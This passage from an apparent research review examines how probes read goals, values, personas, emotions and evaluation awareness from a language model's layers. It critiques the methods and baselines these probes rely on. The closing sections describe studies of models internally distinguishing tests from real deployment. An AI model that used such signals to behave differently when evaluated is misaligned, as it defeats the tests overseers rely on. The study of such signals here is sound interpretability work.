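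All three measurements are correct, but none of them reveals that layer 3 makes the choice. Steering at the last token would reveal this if layer 3 writes its choice along a different direction, because steering would then work after layer 2 and fail after layer 3. So the gap between probing and steering found in studies of real models can appear without an error in either method.

The effect of token position is easy to produce in a real model. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave a 28-layer Llama model short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained probes to predict whether the two things were related. Accuracy peaked around layer 10. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and read the activations at the last word of the filler, the probes were still more accurate than chance, but the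 peaks moved to deeper layers. The relation between a church and an organ was the same in both versions, so the depth of the peak depended partly on which token's activations the probes read and how late attention had brought the information to that token.

### Peaks and plateaus

Researchers usually summarize a depth profile by its peak layer, which works well only if the curve has a clear peak. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined earlier probes of a 12-layer BERT model. The probe for a sentence's tense did best at layer 9, but its accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Calling layer 9 the location of tense would rely heavily on very small differences.

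Plateaus of this kind also appear in newer models. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025), probes for how parts of a text relate to each other improved rapidly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10–15. When a curve has a plateau, the layer where accuracy first comes close to its maximum is more informative than the layer where it peaks, because the first suggests where the information became easy to read at that token, while the location of the peak may be due to chance.

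The layer where a curve peaks can change when the measurement is repeated. Niu and colleagues built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer and token for each sentence. One of their tasks was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. With one random seed for the probe, the layer with the most weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers, and for a cluster of sentences it was layer 12. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 layers and the cluster disappeared.

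Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates its score. Imagine that a property is absent from all 32 layers of a model, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, and that the researcher tests each probe on 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 scores will average about 57%, which looks like a weak but real signal. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their errors are correlated and the best score is usually inflated less than this. Searching over token positions as well increases the inflation, because the best score is then picked from a larger set. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another corrects the score, but does not make the location any more certain. Repeating the choice on resampled data shows how often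 the same layer scores highest.

### Averages over layers

Other summaries use the whole curve. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), the source of a widely repeated claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, used two of them. For the centre of gravity, one probe reads a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights s(l), which add up to 1:

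centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

For the expected layer, the researcher trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the probe before it. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score from adding layer l, then

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

By these measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing.

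Niu and colleagues dispute that reading. A task whose score improved equally at each of 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though no layer mattered more than any other. For all eight tasks in the original study, the largest improvement came in the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the first layer. The tasks with a high expected layer were mostly those whose improvements were spread most evenly. The expected layer correlated with the traditional order at 0.93, but the unevenness of the improvements correlated with that order almost as strongly, at −0.87. The centre of gravity correlated with it at only 0.32, which is too weak to count as evidence with eight tasks.

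They also object to averaging layer numbers, since the numbers only put layers in order. Layer 20 comes after layer 10, but the model has not necessarily done twice as much processing by then. Some improvements were negative, which would be impossible if scores measured information, because each probe could read everything available to the one before it. The drops must come from the probes' training, for instance overfitting to the extra layer.

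An average is even less useful when a profile has two peaks. Bogdan ran some of the same experiments on an 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Probes for relations between two items, and for four-item analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", did best around layers 12–16, got worse, then improved again around layers 25–33. The pattern was clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, as expected, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward and smooths out such dips. Averaging the two peaks would put the location at about layer 21, in the dip between them.

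None of Bogdan's experiments on the 28-layer model produced a double peak. He suggests that large models may move up and down in their level of abstraction, or may run several hierarchies in parallel. He attributes the difference between the models to scale, but he compared only one model of each size, and the larger one was trained to follow instructions.

These two models also illustrate a problem with relative depth. Researchers use this measure, the layer number divided by the number of layers, to compare models of different sizes. In the small model, relations between two items peaked at layers 10–11, or 36–39% of the way up. In the large model, they peaked at 15–20% and 31–41%. Relative depth matches the small model's peak with the large model's second peak, while plain layer numbers put it closer to the first. Choosing between the two measures requires a theory of what extra layers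 do. A larger model might spread the same sequence of steps over more layers, or it might add new steps after the old ones.

### Control labels and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. If the same words occur in the training and test sets, a probe for nouns and verbs could simply learn a list of which words are which. To measure this, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, chosen at random but the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict these control labels. The language model can't have learned anything about them, so any success comes from recognising individual words. The difference between the two probes is called selectivity:

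selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A layer where a probe gets 90% accuracy on real labels and 85% on control labels has a selectivity of 5 points. A layer with 86% and 50% has a selectivity of 36 points, which is much better evidence that the model encodes the property, despite the lower accuracy. Li and Subramani found that a word's identity is easiest to read in the early layers, so memorising each word's label should be easiest there too. An accuracy curve can therefore make the early layers look better than a selectivity curve would.

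Conditional probing makes a similar correction by subtracting what can be predicted from the words alone. Hewitt and colleagues compare a probe that sees only fixed word vectors with one that also sees a layer's activations, and measure how much the activations reduce the prediction error. After this correction, parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. Word vectors already account for most of the easy cases, such as "dog", which is nearly always a noun. The remaining cases require the model to use context, which takes attention and therefore more layers.

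Control labels are less helpful for preferences. If a researcher tests utility probes only on tasks that were absent from their training set, a control probe gains nothing from having memorised random utilities, so it fails whatever the layer contains. Random labels also can't reveal that a utility probe detects only harm. The researcher could check for this by conditioning, which would mean giving both probes a harm rating for each task and measuring how much the activations add to it.

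High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), probe results for syntax did not explain how models performed on targeted syntax tests. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that probes could decode information about complex analogies that prompting did not always elicit.

### Middle layers do well at almost everything

Peaks in the middle layers are so common that a peak there is little evidence about the property under study. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway up. The pattern held for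 ordinary transformers and for Mamba, which doesn't use attention. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that the match between language models and brain recordings also tends to peak in intermediate layers.

Skean and colleagues explain this as a balance. By the middle of the network, a model has discarded some of the surface detail of the text, while the last layers can become too specialised in predicting the next token. To measure how much a layer compresses its inputs, they look at how the variation in its activations is spread across directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation along each independent direction, the entropy is

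S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is low when a few directions account for nearly all the variation in a layer's activations. It dipped markedly in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and changed less across the layers of models trained like BERT to fill in missing words. Image models that predict the next piece of a picture had the same dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training objective rather than to language.

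If a probe for a model's goal peaks halfway through the layers, a probe for the prompt's topic or its author's mood might peak there too. A researcher can check by plotting curves for several other properties, using the same model, prompts and token position. The goal's curve is informative only where it differs from the others.

Properties do differ in their profiles. A later version of the study by Li and Subramani covers eight English linguistic tasks across the 25 models. It places syntax in early layers, meaning and named entities in middle layers, and discourse, which spans several sentences, in late layers. The order was similar in Bogdan's smaller model, where features of single objects peaked in layers 2–7, relations between two objects in layers 8–12, and analogies in layers 10–15. These results support a rough order of processing, despite the doubts about BERT. But the properties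 that peak later also require more context, so a goal that depends on several parts of a prompt would probably peak later than a word's meaning for that reason alone.

### Where fine-tuning changes a network

Another kind of depth profile compares a model before and after further training (fine-tuning). It seems well suited to locating goals that come from training, because the layers that changed most might contain the new goal. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested what such profiles reflect, using 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

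Billa recorded activations for 290 inputs at seven depths. With X for a layer's activations before training and Y for those afterwards, both rescaled to the same overall size, the change at that layer is

change = ‖X − YR‖

where R is the rotation that brings Y as close as possible to X. A change of 0 means that the two sets of activations are identical apart from a rotation, and the maximum of √2 means that they are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values. A positive slope means that the change grows towards the output.

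The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods. How sharply the change concentrated near the output depended mostly on the type of model. On a related measure, the final layer accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT, 98% in GPT-2 and nearly all of it in OPT, an open model from Meta.

This pattern could be a side effect of training, which works backwards from the output and tends to give later layers larger updates. As a control, Billa repeated some runs but rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion, 0.1% per step. If larger updates fully explained the pattern, the slope should have disappeared.

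With this control, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective for BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, where the MLP block takes the attention block's output as part of its input. It stayed positive in only 2 of 8 combinations for Pythia and CodeGen, where the two blocks process the same input in parallel. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, trained to predict the next token, the slope fell from 0.131 to zero. But in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the slope under the same control was 0.265, so the difference between the two designs may not hold in larger models.

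Billa treats a slope that remains after the control as a sign of real structure across depth, but the slope could also come from changes that accumulate from layer to layer. A late layer's activations depend on the weights of every layer below it, so they can shift a great deal even if that layer's own weights barely matter. Accumulation does not always produce a slope, as the small Pythia model shows, but where a slope remains, the control does not rule out accumulation as the cause.

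The experiments did not include instruction training or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the methods most likely to give a chatbot its preferences, and the largest model in the equal-update runs had 1.4 billion parameters. Still, almost any fine-tuning produces a profile that rises towards the output. To find a trained-in goal this way, a researcher would need to fine-tune a second copy of the model for just as long on similar text that doesn't teach the goal, then look for layers that changed more in the first copy.

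## Probes for goals, values and personas

Studies that decode goals, values, personas and emotions from language models place them at almost every depth, from the first few layers to the last. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured and at which token. Even a clear peak at one layer wouldn't show whether the model has the goal or value, because the labels usually describe the input text. For example, a probe could detect that a story is about courage whether or not the model values courage.

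### A goal square in a grid

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B drawings of grids in which each square was one token, with A for the agent and G for the goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers saved the residual stream in layers 7, 15 and 23 at three tokens just before this reasoning and three just after it. They trained a probe to predict from an activation vector and a square's coordinates whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the grid.

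At layer 15, before the model began reasoning, a small nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best prediction of the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even in 15 × 15 grids. It was much worse at identifying walls.

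The depth profile covers only three layers. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe could already find the goal at layer 7. It raised fewer false alarms at layer 15, but at layer 23 it missed more goals and raised more false alarms. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the later layers transform the spatial information for other purposes. The goal's position also became harder to decode after the model had finished reasoning, and the accuracy of the whole map fell from 75% to 60%. Over the same period, a separate decoder trained to predict the model's moves became more accurate on the next move, from 42% to 66%.

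A linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11 × 11 grids, where the nonlinear one reached 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the probe could also explain the gap. For a square at column x and row y, the linear probe computes

score for "goal" = w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the activation vector. The term w·h is the same for every square, so a change in the activations raises or lowers the score everywhere at once and cannot single out one square. The probe would struggle even if the goal's column and row each lay along a direction in the residual stream. When the researchers instead predicted the agent's distance from the goal, which requires no coordinates, linear probes explained 42% of the variance before reasoning and nonlinear ones 40%.

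In this experiment, "goal" means only the square marked G, and a model could represent where that square is without having the goal of reaching it. The probe recovered the agent and the goal better than the walls, possibly because A and G are the only symbols that occur exactly once in the grid. Relevance to the task might also explain the difference, although walls matter for the route too. The useless key in some grids, marked K, would make a good comparison. If a probe found K as easily as G, it would be detecting landmarks. If G were easier to find, and the advantage moved to K when the prompt changed the task to fetching the key, the activations would be tracking the target.

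Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with its decoded maps and found that, on average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They interpret this as the model acting sensibly on a blurred picture of the grid. But some mistakes would also be optimal on a map with the goal randomly shifted by a square or two, so the 57.9% should be compared with the rate on such maps. In nearly every condition, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

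They patched activations between two versions of each grid, which differed in the position of the agent or goal and had no optimal move in common. None of the 456 patches to a single layer (7, 15 or 23) changed the model's move, whether at the grid's tokens or at the tokens the probes had read. Patching all layers at once did change it, either at the grid's tokens or just before the action. The middle layer may therefore be the best of the three for reading the goal's position, but not a place where changing that position redirects the agent.

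*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for goals that the prompt doesn't mark with a symbol. A model writing a merge sort program has to complete several sub-goals in order, and the study searches for an encoding of the next sub-goal that is separate from the model's predictions of the next tokens. It also notes that a transformer can't keep passing a state from token to token through a long text. Information at layer 10 of one token can only affect higher layers at later tokens, so the state would move up at least one layer each time and run out of layers. The model must instead attend to an earlier token or recompute the goal. A profile taken at one token may therefore miss a goal that guides the whole program.

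### Value concepts and value words

Value studies usually probe for broad ideals rather than the worth of a particular option. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for ten such values, including equality, curiosity, discipline and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers collected 800 short texts for each value, half of them related to it, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for how much it brought the value to mind. A linear probe then predicted these scores from the output of each layer's MLP block. Because the probes read these outputs rather than the residual stream, the layer-by-layer results reflect what each layer adds to the stream, not what has accumulated in it.

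The correlation between predicted and actual scores generally rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined or fluctuated. But "middle" covers a wide range. The layers Zhang and colleagues chose for their probing experiments include layer 8 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B (19% of the way up), layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3 8B (44%) and layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3 8B (69%). They chose the layers using the same 80 texts per value that they used in their first test, which may have inflated that test's results.

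To produce the related texts, the researchers started with sentences that had to contain the value's name, so a probe could have scored well by recognising "patriotism" and words that often occur near it. They therefore applied the same probes to stories and to written reasoning about decisions. One story describes children who spend hours deciphering an old diary, but it never mentions curiosity. Each probe still gave higher scores to texts that matched its value than to texts about other values.

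This transfer shows that the probes are not simply spotting names, but a story's subject matter may still be enough to produce the transfer. As a check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how relevant each story was to each value, and the ratings agreed closely with the probes. This supports the claim that the probes detect relevance. It also means that a reader could produce much the same scores from the text alone, so the scores are weak evidence of the probed model's own values.

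Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probe directions as the models read. Steering changed which stories the models judged relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but not how they judged abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A ceiling effect could also explain the difference. The models were already nearly certain about most abstract descriptions, and the researchers had removed such clear-cut cases only from the other two tests.

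Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, studied the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of each text, using 70 matched pairs of examples per value for training and 30 for testing. They kept only probes that scored at least 95% on the test examples, which allows about three mistakes in 60 texts.

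For Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues chose to edit layers 11 to 26 of 32. They excluded the earlier layers because probes did poorly there, and the later ones because edits there made the model's answers less fluent. They take this pattern to suggest that value representations emerge in intermediate layers, but only the lower limit is evidence for that. The information may well remain readable in the last layers, even though editing them harms fluency.

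They also projected each probe direction onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it favours. The conformity direction favoured "conformity" and "compliance", while the hedonism direction favoured "spa", "theater" and "relaxation". The latter words suggest that the hedonism probe relies at least partly on typical settings for pleasure, which a text can describe without recommending pleasure.

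Yang and colleagues selected the 3% of neurons in each MLP block whose outputs aligned most closely with the probe direction, or most directly opposed it, and scaled their activity up or down to change the model's answers. They then asked the model whether people in various dilemmas should choose the option that served a given value. The unedited model favoured achievement in 6% of its answers, and the edited one in 52%. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons can influence what the model recommends.

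Probes could tell achievement texts from their counterparts almost perfectly, so the model had a readable direction for achievement, yet it sided with achievement only 6% of the time. The model need not have opposed achievement, because the scoring counted balanced answers as not favouring the value. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), the source of the matched examples, found that values which Schwartz groups together had similar directions at layer 15. It similarly concluded that a model may understand human values and how they relate without adhering to a consistent set of its own.

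### Voters' preferences

A model can represent a preference without having it, which is easiest to see when the preference belongs to someone else. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used the activations of seven models to predict voting in six national elections. They trained linear probes on parties' answers to voting-advice questionnaires to recognise which party a political position belonged to. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each text, so their results don't depend on the choice of one token.

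Ball and colleagues then found MLP neurons aligned with each party's probe and measured their activations as the model read descriptions of imaginary voters, with details such as age, education and views on immigration. Combined over many voters, these activations often matched real surveys better than the probabilities the models gave for each party. The advantage varied by country and was most consistent for demographic attributes in the United States and the United Kingdom.

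They used layers from 50% to 90% of the way up, a range they describe as a "tunable hyperparameter", meaning a setting to adjust for each application. Of the several ranges they compared, they chose the one where the probes most reliably outperformed their controls across models, countries and random seeds. The range is therefore a sensible default for prediction, but it was not meant to show where political preferences are located.

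On new texts, the probes reached an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.99, compared with 0.33 for control probes trained on randomly shuffled party labels and 0.24 for control probes with random weights. In a separate test on non-political questions, such as which flavour of ice cream a person would order, amplifying the selected neurons made party names more likely, while random vectors of the same size had no significant effect. Ball and colleagues interpret the activations as associations between types of voter and parties, learned from the training data, and state that their findings do not imply that language models hold preferences or beliefs.

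### Personas and emotions

A persona is a description of a kind of person, which a model may read about or be told to play. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied 14 personas defined by personality, ethical theory or politics. For each persona, they used first-person statements that matched it and others that did not. For example, "I am quiet and don't socialize much" is a mismatch for extraversion. To find the best layer, they reduced the activations at the last token to a few main dimensions and measured how far apart the two groups of statements were, without training probes.

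In three 32-layer models, the groups were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31, and Cintas and colleagues conclude that large differences between personas appear only in the final third of the layers. But residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth as each block adds to them, which increases the distance between groups even if they are no easier to tell apart. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. The silhouette score, which is unaffected by overall scale because it compares the distance between groups with the spread within them, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79.

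Across the five personality traits, the silhouette score was already between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1 (a score of 0 would mean that the groups overlap). Cintas and colleagues number layers from 0, so the last token's representation had passed through only two layers and was unlikely to contain much of the statement's meaning. Differences in wording, or in how the statements ended, may account for some of this early separation.

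One study had located emotions in early layers and another in intermediate layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that the datasets and prompts caused this disagreement. They trained classifiers for six emotions on the representation of the prompt's last token at every layer of five models. One version of the prompt contained only the text, another also asked the model to identify the emotion, and a third added worked examples.

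For Twitter posts in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without an instruction peaked at 57% in layers 3 to 7, then settled between 51% and 54% in the upper half of the network. With an instruction to name the emotion, accuracy rose to 81% in layers 25 to 27. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that when the emotion is the answer, keeping it at the last token until the output is useful for the task. The high accuracy in the upper layers may therefore partly reflect the word the model is about to produce.

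They also tested a longer instruction with the same intent, to check whether prompt length explained the effect of the worked examples. On the Twitter posts, accuracy with this instruction never exceeded 58%, and the profile looked much like the one with no instruction. So the wording of a request can change the profile even when its purpose stays the same.

Other results suggest a more stable underlying representation. Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted directions from one dataset that separated pairs of emotions in other datasets about as well as directions extracted from those datasets. However, their activation patching succeeded more often only when they patched several consecutive layers, similar to the result in the grid world.

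### The profiles side by side

Five of the studies used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, so their layer numbers can be compared directly. The table gives results for these models, except in the first row, which is for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Study | What the labels describe | Where the researchers read activations | Layers favoured | Basis for the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | Contents of each grid square | Tokens just before reasoning | 15, out of 7, 15 and 23 | Accuracy of a nonlinear probe |
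| Zhang and colleagues | Relevance of each word to a value | Every token, MLP output | 14 | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a text expresses a value | Last token | 11–26 | Probe accuracy and fluent output |
| Ball and colleagues | Party that takes a position | Average over all tokens | About 16–28 | Margin over control probes |
| Cintas and colleagues | Whether a statement fits a persona | Last token | 20–31 | Distance between groups |
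| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Emotion in a Twitter post | Last token of the prompt | 3–7 without an instruction, 25–27 with one | Accuracy of a linear classifier |

Zhang's group measured what each MLP block contributes, whereas Cintas's group measured distances in the whole residual stream, so the table does not show that values lie below personas in Llama. The two emotion profiles come from the same model, posts and type of classifier, yet their peaks are about 20 layers apart, farther than most of the other rows are from each other. Some of the ranges overlap in the middle of the network, but many unrelated properties are also easy to read there.

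### Held or mentioned

Here, a model holds a value if the value affects its choices across situations where the prompt doesn't supply it. A model doesn't necessarily hold a value that a text mentions or attributes to a character, or one that a prompt assigns, for example by telling the model to answer as someone who puts tradition first. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) separates such prompted values from intrinsic ones, which a model expresses without an instruction, and notes that researchers have looked for activations related to both kinds.

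None of the probes in the table had to distinguish a value the model holds from one the prompt mentions, because their labels describe what is in the prompt. The decoder for future moves in the grid world comes closer, since its labels are the model's own actions. But the grid determines which moves are best, and the model usually makes one of them, so a path-finding program could predict many of the model's moves without the activations.

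The steering and editing results also show that value directions can affect choices. But adding a direction for equality may work much like adding a sentence about equality to the prompt, and a model with no lasting commitment to equality could respond to either. These experiments show that the model can use the concept of equality in a decision, but not how much weight it gives equality when nobody intervenes.

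A better test would keep the text fixed and let the model's choice vary. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a model to have different priorities, gives both the same dilemmas and keeps only those on which they disagree. Every dilemma then appears twice with opposite labels, so a predictor given only the dilemma scores exactly 50%. A probe that scores higher must be using something that differs between the copies. The researcher would also need to vary which copy favours the first option, or the probe could succeed by identifying the copy alone.

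### Which baseline answers which doubt

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have reached its score by chance or through an error in the test procedure. Ball's group passed this check easily. But a probe that relies entirely on the texts' subject matter will also pass, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and texts as well as the one between labels and activations. Comparing a probe with one that has random weights has the same limitation.

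A bag-of-words baseline, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores order, tests whether vocabulary alone is enough. It would be particularly informative for the hedonism probe, whose examples mention spas and theatres. Researchers who average over tokens can approximate this baseline by running their probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. If the model doesn't add position information at that stage, the average of those vectors depends only on which tokens occur and how often. This doesn't work for studies that read only the last token, because the vector that enters the first layer for that token carries no information about the rest of the text.

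A separate text encoder is a more demanding baseline because it can recognise that the diary story is about curiosity. The three outside models that rated Zhang's stories could serve as this baseline. If their ratings predict the labels as well as the probe does, the probe gives no reason to attribute the value to the model, although the model might still have it. If the probe predicts the model's own choices better than the encoder does, including on new topics, the content of the text alone is less likely to explain the probe's success.

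A probe for the goal square can't beat a text baseline, because a program can find the letter G with perfect accuracy. The useful control here keeps the grid the same and changes the instruction, so that the model has to reach G in one run, avoid it in another and only describe the grid in a third. If a probe is trained to find the target in some of these runs, its prediction should move to a different square in the others as the instruction changes.

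## Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the best-studied part of situational awareness, partly because labels for it are easy to get. Researchers can take thousands of prompts each from published benchmarks and logs of real conversations, then train a probe to distinguish the two sets. But benchmark prompts differ from real ones in layout, topic and length, so the probe may detect these differences instead of evaluation awareness.

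### Contrastive prompts and 480 probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers. One of their training sets consisted of short questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They ran each question once with each answer and saved the activations at the answer. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction v at each layer. To score a new prompt with T tokens, they projected the activation h at each token onto this direction and took the average:

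score = (1/T) Σ h·v

They trained one of these probes for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, which made 480 in total. They tested the probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

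The best probe reached 0.829 at layer 24, but Nguyen and colleagues had built it from the same dataset they tested it on. The probe built from simple yes-or-no questions reached 0.816 at layer 23. Random directions at that layer scored 0.517, prompt length scored 0.584, and the number of special characters scored 0.598. So the probe detects more than length or punctuation, but these controls don't rule out that it responds to the layout of exam questions.

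Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distinction is clearest in the earlier layers, because their four best probes came from layers 23 and 24, while a probe at layer 71 scored only 0.642. But the layer 71 probe was the best of the 80 from its training set, so that training set may have produced poor probes at every layer. A fair comparison would use probes from the same training set at every layer.

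They also applied the layer-23 probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified all the prompts in one set as tests, 94% and 81% in two others, and 37% in the last. They suggest that models already represent such tests as artificial. However, they noticed that prompts with test-like scores often had more structure or formatting, and that some maths questions from real users got test-like scores because they resembled benchmark problems.

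### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same yes-or-no questions to build probes for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, roughly following a power law, and the best layer was usually in the early-to-middle part of the network.

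There are several reasons to doubt that this is a general law. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size and tended to peak in late layers, but kept Gemma 3 27B, which peaked at layer 3. For GPT-OSS-20B, the peak score depended heavily on the chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message. The measure also treats a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which ranks prompts backwards, the same as one with an AUROC of 0.7. Finally, larger models usually have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score well by chance.

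*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and reports its highest AUROC, 0.860, for a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion reached 0.718. But scores rose with size among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.810 at 12 billion, so the trend may hold within some model families.

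### Benchmark format or test context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether probes detect the purpose of a prompt or only its layout. She used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and assembled four sets of prompts that cross context (testing a model or helping a user) with format (a rigid benchmark template or free text):

- **Evaluation in benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
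- **Deployment in casual format:** users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Deployment in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- **Evaluation in casual format:** the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

Standard probe training uses only the first two sets, in which format always matches context. Devbunova trained such a probe on the activation at the last token, using ShareGPT messages selected to match the benchmark questions in length. At layer 24, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the casual user messages as evaluation.

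On the other two sets, however, the probe followed the format and got the context wrong. It classified 94.5% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format as evaluation, and 0% of the casual evaluation prompts. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without a template had almost no effect, so the template mattered rather than the tone. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites at first included answers by mistake, and removing these answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

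Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. On held-out prompts at layer 24, this paired training cut the first figure from 94.5% to 7.2% and raised the second from 0% to 100%. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at five layers, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Standard probe: deployment in benchmark format | Standard probe: casual evaluation | Paired probe: deployment in benchmark format | Paired probe: casual evaluation |
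|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 98.6% |
| 16 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 94.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 99.5% |
| 31 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |

Both probes give nearly flat curves from layer 8 to layer 31. On ordinary benchmark questions and casual user messages, both are about 99% accurate at every layer in the table. That depth profile alone cannot distinguish the probe that follows format from the one that does better on the crossed sets. High selectivity would not distinguish them either, because a benchmark's layout is a real property of the prompt, not an arbitrary label. The flat curves also do not show where the model processes format or context, since both kinds of information could have entered the residual stream before layer 8, the lowest layer Devbunova tested.

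The paired probe is better controlled, but it may not detect test context either. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue may contain nothing that marks it as a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe learned to recognise MuTual's style. The MuTual prompts were also shorter than the others, and both deployment sets came from ShareGPT, so prompt length and ShareGPT's typical topics could have helped the probe too. The paired probe had also trained on other examples from all four sets, whereas the standard probe had to classify kinds of prompt it had never seen.

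Devbunova also gave both probes harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. Both probes classified every request as deployment. A stronger test of paired training would use a new source for each of the four combinations of format and context, and would cover more than one model.

Format also affects models' answers about prompts. Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models could tell evaluation from deployment when asked, and the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.508 on the crossed sets.

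Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal signal that doesn't depend on format. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed above 0.98 in the Gemma 2 model, although the rewrites cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. But these rewrites only added the same text before or after every prompt, so the probe could still use the original wording and layout.

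### Peaks that move

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study from August 2026, built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair gave the same task but differed in statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models tested, the probe at the best layer separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions scored near 0.5.

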